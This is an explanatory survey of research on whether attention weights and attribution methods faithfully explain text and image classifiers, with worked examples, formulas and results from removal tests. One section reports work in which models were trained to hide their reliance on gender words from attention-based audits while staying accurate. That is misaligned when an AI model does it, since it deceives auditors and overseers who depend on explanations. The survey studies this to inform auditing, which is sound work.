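# Whether attention and attribution scores are faithful, and how masking and retraining change the answer

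## Attention, attribution scores and what "faithful" means

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a film review or a photograph, and scores each of several possible labels. A neural network classifier gives no reasons for its label, so people who want to know which words or parts of the picture mattered can look at attention weights or attribution scores. Attention weights are part of the model's own computation. Attribution scores come from a separate procedure, called an attribution method, which gives each element of the input a number for its importance to one output. Both can mislead, so researchers test whether they are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect what the model used to reach its output. The usual test removes the parts of the input with the highest numbers and measures how much the output degrades.

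### Attention as a weighted average

Text models read their input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Vision transformers read theirs as patches, small squares of the image. Inside the model each token or patch has a vector, a list of numbers that represents it, and at some point the model has to pool these vectors. Attention is a way of pooling in which the shares depend on the input. The model computes a raw score $e_i$ for every position $i$, the softmax function turns the raw scores into shares, and the shares weight the average:

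$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector at position $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

Suppose the words in "a dull film" have raw scores of 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives attention weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Let each word's vector be a single number, with negative numbers indicating a bad review: 0 for "a", −3 for "dull" and 0.4 for "film". The weighted average is about −1.9, and nearly all of it comes from "dull".

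The weights are easy to read as an explanation because they take no extra computation, there is one per word, they sum to 1, and a weight of 0.67 on "dull" seems to mean that two thirds of the model's verdict came from that word. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes how attention came to be valued both for improving performance and for offering some explanation of it, until other researchers began to dispute its value as an explanation.

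The arithmetic gives some reason to doubt that attention weights are faithful. If the vector for "dull" held 0 instead of −3, the word would add nothing to the average, even with the same weight. Earlier layers have also usually mixed each word with its neighbours before attention pools the vectors, so the vector at "film" may carry much of what "dull" contributed. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, name this mixing as the likely reason why attention weights often fail as explanations. The weights are also the same for every label, because the model computes them before it scores any label.

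### Five attribution methods

An attribution method takes a trained model, an input $x$ with elements $x_1, \dots, x_d$, and a class $c$ whose score $f_c(x)$ we want to explain. It returns a number $\phi_i$ for each element $x_i$.

The **gradient** is the simplest:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures how fast the class score changes when $x_i$ changes by a tiny amount. A colour pixel has three such derivatives and a word vector has hundreds, so users typically merge them into one number by taking a norm, which discards the sign. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, object that the gradient shows what change would make an image more or less like a car, whereas people want to know what in the image supports classifying it as a car.

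**Input times gradient** multiplies by the value of the element itself:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, where the output is a sum of terms $w_i x_i$, gradient times input gives exactly the term that each element adds. In a deep network it is only a local approximation. It also gives 0 to any element whose value is 0, so a black pixel with value 0 can never count as important, even in a picture where the blackness is the evidence.

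**Integrated gradients** compares the input with a reference input $x'$ that should carry no information, and averages the gradient along the straight line between the two:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, suggests a black image or an all-zero word vector as the reference. Averaging the gradient along the path fixes a defect of the plain gradient. Suppose a model has one input, $x$, and its output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, as though the input did not matter. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5 and integrated gradients gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole difference between the two outputs. In general, the scores sum to $f_c(x)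 - f_c(x')$, a property called completeness.

**Leave-one-out** needs no calculus:

$$\phi_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without element $i$. For images the same idea usually works on regions, since one pixel among fifty thousand rarely changes anything.

**Grad-CAM** works on convolutional image networks, which pass many small filters over the image and record in a map $A^k$ where filter $k$ responds. The method weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the maps up and keeps the positive part:

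$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad \phi_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

with $Z$ the number of locations $(u,v)$ in a map.

| Score | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | One run of a model that has attention | A share per position, the same for every class |
| Gradient | The model's internals and one class | A sensitivity per element, often without sign |
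| Input times gradient | The same, plus the input's own values | A signed number per element |
| Integrated gradients | The same, plus a reference input and gradients at many points on the path | Signed numbers that sum to a known difference |
| Leave-one-out | Outputs only, with one extra run per element | A signed change in score per element |
| Grad-CAM | A convolutional layer and its gradients | A coarse map of numbers that are zero or positive |

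These procedures give different answers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction stayed below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. Each method depends on a choice of what to compare the input with, or of how to move between the two, and a heatmap alone does not show that choice. Someone with two different heatmaps for one prediction therefore needs a way to tell which is more faithful to the model.

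### Faithful is not the same as convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the definitions in current use. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a second model trained on human-written reasons will produce fluent, sensible reasons for whatever the first model decides, but nothing ties those reasons to the first model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, accompanied by a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

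Testing explanations on users does not avoid this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the heatmaps that highlight words and would make better decisions with them, even though every heatmap would misrepresent what the model relied on. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

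They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so every method will depart from the model on some inputs. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts both the distinction and the idea of degrees.

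### The removal test

If a model relied on certain words, taking them away should hurt its prediction. A removal test turns that thought into a procedure:

1. Run the model on the full input and record the score of the predicted class. This class stays fixed throughout.
2. Rank the elements by attribution score, highest first.
3. Remove the top element, or the top few.
4. Run the model again and record the score of the same class.
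5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a set share of the input is gone.
6. Do the whole thing again with the elements in random order. This is the random control.

This example applies it to one sentence, using invented numbers. A model reads "the film was painfully dull" and gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.92. Method A ranks the words in the order dull, painfully, film, was, the. Method B ranks them in the order film, dull, painfully, was, the. The last column shows the average over all possible rankings.

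| Words removed | Method A | Method B | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average drop from 0.92 over the six rows is 0.31 for method A, 0.25 for method B and 0.19 for the random order. Method A has the largest drop, as it should. Method B also does clearly better than the random order, even though it ranks "film" first, so outperforming the random control is a fairly easy test to pass.

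Samek and colleagues used this average drop for images in 2015, under the name "area over the perturbation curve". With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ removals and $L$ removals in all, it is

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big[f_c\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f_c\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big]$$

averaged over many images. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, up to 100 squares or 15.7% of the image, on 5,040 images from each of three collections. The random control earned its place. On one collection of scenes, SUN397, gradient heatmaps did worse than a random order, while on MIT Places the same classifier's gradient heatmaps beat the random order, at least for the first removals. Samek and colleagues put the difference down to the classifier's training, which had used MIT Places images and nothing from SUN397.

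Image researchers now mostly know the test as a pair of curves from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The **deletion** curve plots the class probability as pixels are removed, most important first, so a small area under it is good. The **insertion** curve plots the probability as pixels are restored to a heavily blurred copy of the image in the same order, so a large area is good. The paper's attribution method, also called RISE, covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages them, giving more weight to masks that kept the class probability high. On ImageNet photographs and a standard network, ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The paper's table of scores doesn't include a random order, so it shows how the methods compare with each other but not how far any of them is from chance.

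For text the corresponding pair comes from DeYoung and colleagues. Let $r$ be the set of top-scored tokens:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_c(x) - f_c(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f_c(x) - f_c(r)$$

**Comprehensiveness** is the drop after deleting the top tokens, and higher is better. **Sufficiency** is the drop after keeping only those tokens, and lower is better. In the sentence above, using each method's top token, comprehensiveness is 0.22 for method A and 0.01 for method B. If "dull" alone yields 0.85 and "film" alone 0.51 (also invented numbers), sufficiency is 0.07 for A and 0.41 for B. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens to avoid relying on one cut-off, and they also report ten runs with random scores.

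DeYoung and colleagues' results show that plausibility and faithfulness can differ widely. One dataset asks a model to read reports of clinical trials and judge whether a treatment worked. Attention weights there agreed well with the passages that human annotators had marked, at 0.506 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.014 for random scores. But on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, attention got −0.002 and random scores −0.001. The classifier was weak (an F1 score of 0.429), and DeYoung and colleagues note that with poor classifiers, any scores tend to differ little from random ones. On film reviews, where the classifier's F1 score was 0.970, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.129, compared with 0.058 for random scores.

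### No answer key, and criteria that disagree

Nobody has the correct explanation of an ordinary trained network, so the scores cannot be compared with it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human labels of the "right" evidence do not solve this, since they record what a person would have used. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that may call a picture a car partly because of the road. A check against the car's outline would penalise an explanation for correctly including the road. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3, where some of the evidence is the absence of strokes on the left that would have made it an 8.

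Researchers therefore use removal tests in place of an answer key. These tests assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption. They report that much of the literature relies on it, but they decline to endorse it.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even for the same model and input. They construct a model with four input features and a score of 20 when all four are present. One explanation names features 2 and 3 as the most important, and the other names 3 and 4. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the named features are kept, so lower is better. The score falls to 7 with only 2 and 3 and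 to 6 with only 3 and 4, which gives drops of 13 and 14, so the first explanation does better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the named features are deleted, so higher is better. The score falls to 5 without 2 and 3 and to 1 without 3 and 4, which gives drops of 15 and 19, so the second explanation does better.

Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time causes drops of 12, 3, 2 and 1 points, so leave-one-out ranks features 1 and 2 highest. These scores are exactly right about single removals, but they come last on both of the other criteria, with a sufficiency of 19 and a comprehensiveness of 14, because features 1 and 2 contribute almost nothing without features 3 and 4.

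This is a toy model that its makers designed to produce the reversal, and it cannot show how often real models behave this way. The ERASER results give some idea. On five of the seven datasets the gradient beats attention on comprehensiveness while attention beats the gradient on sufficiency. The gaps in sufficiency are tiny on all five, between 0.009 and 0.015. On the same five datasets a third method, LIME, beats both on both criteria. So the two criteria can agree when one method is well ahead and part ways when the contest is close. (LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. That is close kin to what the test itself does, and may have helped it.)

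Image tests show a similar split. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), maps that spread importance widely score better on insertion, because the secondary regions add useful detail early, while sharp maps score better on deletion. That would explain why RISE does best on insertion and the paper's own method does best on deletion. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and stays close to it for longer.

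Shanklin and colleagues think that which of these criteria is right depends on how the explanation will be used. A list of important words can mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to produce it, and the two claims need different tests. Their example is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects evenly gives credit history and card use 2 points each, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the card use would have lowered the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. The notice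 would not prompt an applicant whose card use was misreported to check it.

A removal test also requires two choices that the formulas don't specify. The first is what to put in place of a removed input, such as a grey pixel, a blur, noise, a mask token or nothing at all. Deleting words from a review can leave "The was painfully", which is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. The model may then lose confidence because the input is strange and not because evidence is missing. The second choice is whether to retrain. A tester can keep the original model, as all the tests above do, or remove the same inputs from the training data and train a new model, as ROAR (Remove And Retrain) does. The new model has been trained on inputs with gaps, so they are no longer unfamiliar, but it is a different model from the one whose prediction the scores were supposed to explain.

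## Attention weights in recurrent text classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019) brought the dispute over attention as explanation to prominence with *Attention is not Explanation*, which argued that attention weights do not explain the predictions of a fairly small kind of model, a recurrent network with a single attention layer. Six months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the experiments did not support so broad a conclusion. The two papers use the same model and most of the same datasets, so they disagree less about the results than about what the tests measure.

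### A bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates a vector that summarises what it has read so far. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the old summary survives each update. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, reads the text once in each direction and joins the two summaries at every position $t$ into a single vector, the hidden state $h_t$. The attention layer turns raw scores $e_t$ into weights $\alpha_t$ with the softmax function, as before, and pools the hidden states. A linear layer turns the result into a score $z$ for the label:

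$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t), \qquad z = \theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b$$

Training sets the values of $v$, $W$, $\theta$ and $b$. With two labels, a sigmoid function converts $z$ into a probability, so $z = 0$ gives 0.5.

The two passes in this model mix information from neighbouring words. In "the film was painfully dull", the right-to-left pass processes "dull" before "film", but a heatmap assigns the weight at the position of "film" to that word alone.

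Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rewrite the last step in a form that explains much of what follows. Since the weights add up to 1,

$$z = \sum_t \alpha_t z_t, \qquad z_t = \theta \cdot h_t + b$$

Here $z_t$, the position score, is the score the model would give if all the attention went to position $t$. Suppose the three words of "a dull film" have position scores of −3.1, −3.4 and −3.2, because the BiLSTM has spread the negative sentiment to all three. Then every possible set of attention weights gives a $z$ between −3.4 and −3.1, and a probability of "positive" between 0.03 and 0.04.

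Real models come closer to this than one might expect. For texts that the model classified correctly, Tutek and Šnajder computed the probability that each hidden state alone would assign to the predicted label. A neutral word should give about 0.5. The average over all words was 0.71 on sentences from film reviews and 0.89 on news articles.

For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained a model that doesn't mix information between words. Its "averaging" encoder computes each hidden state only from the word at that position.

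### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, they should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. They used Kendall's τ to compare attention with gradients and with leave-one-out. τ is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the two rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

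The table gives the mean τ between attention and each measure for one of the two labels in each task. The other label's figures are within 0.09 of these.

| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
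| AG News (world or business) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge notes) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia (hospital discharge notes) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

In the BiLSTM, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. The only exception was SNLI, a dataset where the model judges whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing and did not revisit it.

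One possible complaint is that most words in a review hardly matter, so their order is noise, and the noise drags τ down. Jain and Wallace accept that this could happen. They answer that noise should also have depressed the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and that the averaging encoder, with the same irrelevant words, had high correlations. The first answer is good. The second is weaker than it looks, because in the averaging encoder a word reaches the output only through its own hidden state. With the attention weights held fixed, as Jain and Wallace held them, the gradient for word $t$ is

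$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t \, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

so the attention weight is a factor of the very score it is supposed to match. In the BiLSTM the gradient is a sum over all positions, $\sum_s \alpha_s\, \theta \cdot \partial h_s / \partial x_t$, and a word with almost no attention can still have a large gradient through its neighbours' hidden states. The contrast between the two encoders is good evidence that mixing causes the mismatch, but poor evidence about noise.

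A deeper objection is that neither gradients nor leave-one-out provides a ground truth. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, and add that how high the correlation should be is a subjective question. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared five newer attribution methods with attention and with one another: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares the network's internal activations with those for a reference input), two versions of SHAP built on those two methods, and LIME. On DistilBERT, a small transformer, τ ranged from 0.00 to 0.29 between methods that were not variants of each other. Neely and colleagues argue that when attribution methods give such different results, it makes little sense to reject attention for differing from them, and that researchers should stop using rank correlation for this purpose.

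This is a fair criticism of the test in general, but their own figures weaken it for the model that Jain and Wallace studied. On a BiLSTM reading single texts (SST and IMDB), the five attribution methods agreed with one another at 0.44 to 0.97, while attention agreed with them at only 0.11 to 0.25. Some of the agreement among the five arises because four of them form two closely related pairs. But LIME, which uses only the model's outputs, still agreed with the other four at 0.44 to 0.65, so attention was the outlier in this setting. The pattern did not hold for sentence pairs, even with the BiLSTM. On SNLI, attention agreed with DeepLIFT better (0.32) than LIME did (0.17).

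Agreement among attribution methods could reflect a shared error. τ is also a crude measure of agreement. Neely and colleagues show a sentence on which most of the heatmaps for DistilBERT highlight roughly the same words, yet the average τ is 0.01. They suggest instead having people judge whether explanations match human intuition, but this would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Other weights, same output

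Jain and Wallace's more famous experiment kept the hidden states fixed and replaced the attention weights. They argued that if the weights explain the prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction.

The first experiment randomly shuffled the attention weights across the positions in each text 100 times and measured the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even when one word had held a large share of the attention. In one negative film review, "waste" had a heavy weight, but shuffling the weights changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.006.

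Jain and Wallace then used an optimiser to search, for each text, for weights as far as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the distance between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and 0.69 for sets that share no position. For many texts, the optimiser found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. In the "waste" review, it found weights that concentrate on "was" and yield essentially the same prediction. Jain and Wallace object that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

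The position scores show how this can happen. If nearly every hidden state already encodes the predicted label, the model can average them in any proportion and get the same answer. The hidden state at "was" may well support "negative", because the BiLSTM has copied evidence into it from "waste". The alternative heatmap then correctly identifies which hidden states are enough for the prediction, but not which words are. The same is true of the original heatmap, although the word it highlights happens to look sensible.

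Hospital notes about diabetes were the main exception. When the model had predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot and the optimiser found few distant alternatives. Jain and Wallace put this down to a handful of words that almost settle the diagnosis. Tutek and Šnajder later saw the same thing in a starker form: on this dataset any replacement of the trained weights reduced the F1 score to 0. (The F1 score is a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that takes account of both missed cases and false alarms.)

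### Could a trained model produce those weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter had two objections to the swapped weights. The first is that the model did not produce them. Training fits the attention layer together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace replaced that layer's output with weights chosen separately for each text. An IMDB review has 179 tokens on average, so the optimiser could adjust 179 weights and had only one output to preserve, which makes its success unsurprising. The second objection is that a heatmap can be one of several explanations, so finding another does not refute it. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated both objections, acknowledging that the alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention layer and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

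Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, on the two-label datasets.

**Uniform weights.** Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same BiLSTM with every attention weight fixed at the same value. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia, from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST. On the two news datasets it fell by less than 0.01. They dropped the news datasets because a model that does not need attention cannot be used to test it. That was reasonable for their purposes, but the result supports Jain and Wallace, and it gives anyone who has trained such a model on news articles reason to doubt its attention heatmap.

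**Random seeds.** Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary from this alone. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. On Diabetes they varied widely for texts without the diagnosis, which makes the very different alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those texts less impressive. Variation between seeds does not by itself show that attention is unfaithful, because two separately trained models may rely on different words.

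Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversarial model to copy the original model's predictions while moving its attention as far from the original's as possible. One set of parameters had to work for every text, whereas the earlier alternative weights were written by hand for each text. The results varied by dataset. On IMDB, the new model's weights reached an average divergence of 0.615 from the original, close to the maximum of 0.69, and its F1 score of 0.905 was as good as the original's. On Diabetes, the divergence reached 0.646, but F1 fell substantially, to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that Jain and Wallace's method considerably exaggerated how freely the weights can move, but they confirm that alternative weights exist.

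Tutek and Šnajder repeated this experiment and were reluctant to conclude much from it. Forcing the new model to copy the old one's mistakes pushes it to learn the same patterns in the data, which may also make its attention weights similar. When the weights do differ, it is unclear whether the new ones fall on irrelevant words or on other good evidence.

The last test gives one model's attention weights to a much simpler model, which processes each word separately and uses the weights to average the results. If the weights mark important words, they should improve the simpler model's classifications. The table gives F1 scores.

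| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary BiLSTM's weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned itself, while the adversary's weights did much worse on every dataset except Anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the weights from ordinary training contain something meaningful that the adversary's weights lack.

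I think that much is hard to deny, but it is not quite faithfulness.

The test measures whether the weights are useful to a different model, but the BiLSTM computes them after reading the whole text, so they can also reveal its prediction (for instance, by favouring positive words in a review it rates as positive). The adversary's row also supports Jain and Wallace, because it shows that an accurate BiLSTM can have attention weights that are a poor guide to the useful words. On IMDB, the adversary classified reviews as well as the original BiLSTM did, yet its weights lowered the simple model's score to 0.700.

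### Zeroing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test of attention. They ignored the original words and tested only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed, which they call a decision flip. The rescaling keeps the pooled vector from shrinking to a size that did not occur in training.

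Serrano and Smith's models sort questions by topic or predict review ratings, with five or ten possible labels. Some have a single attention layer over all the words. Others are hierarchical, with one attention layer that pools words into sentences and another that pools sentences into a document. In the hierarchical models, Serrano and Smith tested the last attention layer.

Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, and when it had less effect, the two weights tended to be nearly equal. But the effect was often tiny. In the hierarchical recurrent models, between 7.6 and 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, had their decision flipped by removing the largest weight but not by removing a random one. In 84.2 to 89.6% of texts, neither removal flipped the decision. These models typically attend over ten sentences or fewer, so the sentence with the largest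 weight is a sizeable part of the document.

The position scores again help to explain this. Removing position $i$ and rescaling the other weights changes the score of a label by

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(z - z_i)$$

Removing a position and renormalizing the remaining weights shifts the overall score by an amount that depends on both the position's attention weight $\alpha_i$ and the difference between its own score and the overall score. Attention gives only $\alpha_i$. Removing a position with a weight of 0.5 and a difference of 0.1 shifts the result by only 0.1, while removing one with a weight of 0.1 and a difference of 3 shifts it by 0.33.

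Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights in ranked order, from the top down, until the model's decision flipped. A good ranking should flip it after few removals. They ranked the weights by size, at random, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. Ranking by size often beat the random order, but ranking by gradient usually beat both. In every model with an encoder, texts where the gradient ranking flipped the decision sooner outnumbered texts where the size ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often did slightly better than the gradient alone, so the weights do contain some information.

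The less the encoder mixed information across positions, the sooner removing attention weights flipped the model's decision. In the single-layer recurrent models, a flip often required removing a large fraction of hundreds of weights. Flips came much sooner in models whose encoder sees only two neighbours on each side, and sooner still in models with no encoder. In the models with no encoder, attention also ranked positions about as well as the gradient did, or better.

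If a decision stays the same after the top-ranked sentence is removed, the ranking may still be sound. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to support the label, and Serrano and Smith acknowledge this redundancy. But redundancy cannot explain why the gradient found smaller sets of sentences whose removal changed the decision. A better defence of attention is that the comparison favours a class-specific score. The gradient measures support for the label the model chose, whereas a large attention weight may fall on a sentence that supports a different label, and removing that sentence strengthens the decision. Serrano and Smith concede that their test would miss this kind of importance. A reader who takes a heatmap to show the reasons for the chosen label would also miss it.

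### Training a model to hide what it uses

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) changed the attention weights through training, with an auditor in mind. They listed words that a model should not use, such as "she" and "Mr.", and added a training penalty for attention to those words.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data that the researchers had skewed so that gender helped predict the answer. An ordinary BiLSTM reached 96.4% accuracy and gave 50.3% of its attention to words that reveal gender. When training penalised attention to those words, their share fell to 0.08% and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model trained on biographies without the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model must still have been using them.

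Pruthi and colleagues also traced how the penalised models stayed accurate. In a second task, where pronouns alone determine the label, they set the penalised BiLSTM's remaining attention on pronouns to zero. The model still classified over 99% of texts correctly, because the hidden states of neighbouring words carried the information. A model without an encoder fell to about 50% under the same treatment, because it had kept its accuracy by enlarging the pronouns' vectors to offset their tiny attention weights.

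Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies, 50 for each kind of attention. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and none with the penalised model. On a trustworthiness scale from 1 to 4, they rated the misleading highlights 2.67 and the ordinary ones 3.00. Three people is a very small sample, although they agreed almost perfectly.

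The trick did not always work. When each input was a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and every word of the review was forbidden, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the model was too small to do both jobs. On letters of reference, the forbidden items were the student's rank and percentile. The BiLSTM was no more accurate under the stronger penalty (74.2%) than it was without those items (74.7%), so it may have stopped using them.

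The experiment implies little directly about a model that nobody has tampered with. Ordinary training doesn't reward hiding anything, and Pruthi and colleagues leave open what ordinary weights reveal. Their baseline is mildly encouraging, since gender words made up 6.5% of the biographies and drew half of the ordinary model's attention. But the experiment does show that low attention to a word is no evidence that the model ignores it unless one also knows how the model was trained, and an outside auditor may have to rely on the developer's account of the training.

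### Training attention to matter more

If mixing is the problem, a developer could train the model to mix less. Tutek and Šnajder tried several ways of keeping each hidden state close to its own word. "Tying" adds a penalty for the distance between the hidden state and the word's vector. Another method hides some words during training and has the model also predict them from context. They then shuffled the trained attention weights and measured how far the F1 score fell. They reasoned that if a model's predictions depend on these weights, there is less room for alternative explanations. These are the results in percentage points, for the form of attention given above.

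| Dataset | F1, ordinary | Loss when shuffled | F1, tying | Loss when shuffled | F1, word prediction | Loss when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 | 82.8 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 | 95.2 | 6.6 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 87.5 | 26.5 |

Tying lowered F1 by about one point and made the predictions three to four times as sensitive to the weights. Word prediction was less dependable. With dot-product attention, another common form, it made the model slightly less sensitive than the ordinary one on SST and IMDB. In preliminary runs with deeper networks, attention had become almost irrelevant to the output of an ordinary three-layer BiLSTM, which lost only 0.7 points on SST and 0.1 on AG News when its weights were shuffled.

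Sensitivity is necessary for faithful weights but does not guarantee them. A model could depend heavily on its weights and still place them on hidden states that contain mostly information from other words, though tying makes that less likely. Tutek and Šnajder also define relevant words as those a human reader would judge relevant, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility. They do not claim to have solved the problem, and they warn that even one bad explanation could have consequences where people act on it.

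### Why attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when attribution methods already exist. *Order in the Court*, a 2021 workshop paper by Neely's group, cites this question alongside a list of attempts to repair attention. According to Neely and colleagues, Bastings and Filippova recommend explaining predictions with methods designed for that purpose.

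For the BiLSTM, the case for using gradients or leave-one-out instead of attention weights is strong. Both measure a word's effect on the output through the whole network, whereas an attention weight leaves out the encoder before it and the classifier after it. Attention takes less compute, but a gradient needs only one backward pass through a small network.

Attribution methods can fail the same faithfulness tests as attention, even though they were designed for explanation. The argument is a reason to try them first, but their results still need checking. It also leaves attention useful for people who want to know what the attention layer itself is doing.

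### What remains in dispute for this model

Several experiments show that a word's attention weight in a BiLSTM does not reliably measure how much that word contributed to the prediction. The mismatch is smaller when the encoder mixes less information across words, and the weights can matter when a few words decide the prediction, as in the diabetes notes. Anyone using such a model can check it quickly by shuffling the weights; if the predictions hardly change, the heatmap explains little about them.

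We still don't know how often the most-attended words in an ordinary model are not the ones it relies on. None of these tests has a known set of correct words to check against, and attention in the same kind of model often passes a test that removes words and retrains the model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides of the original debate rest mainly on experiments, and results on a dozen datasets do not show what will happen on another.

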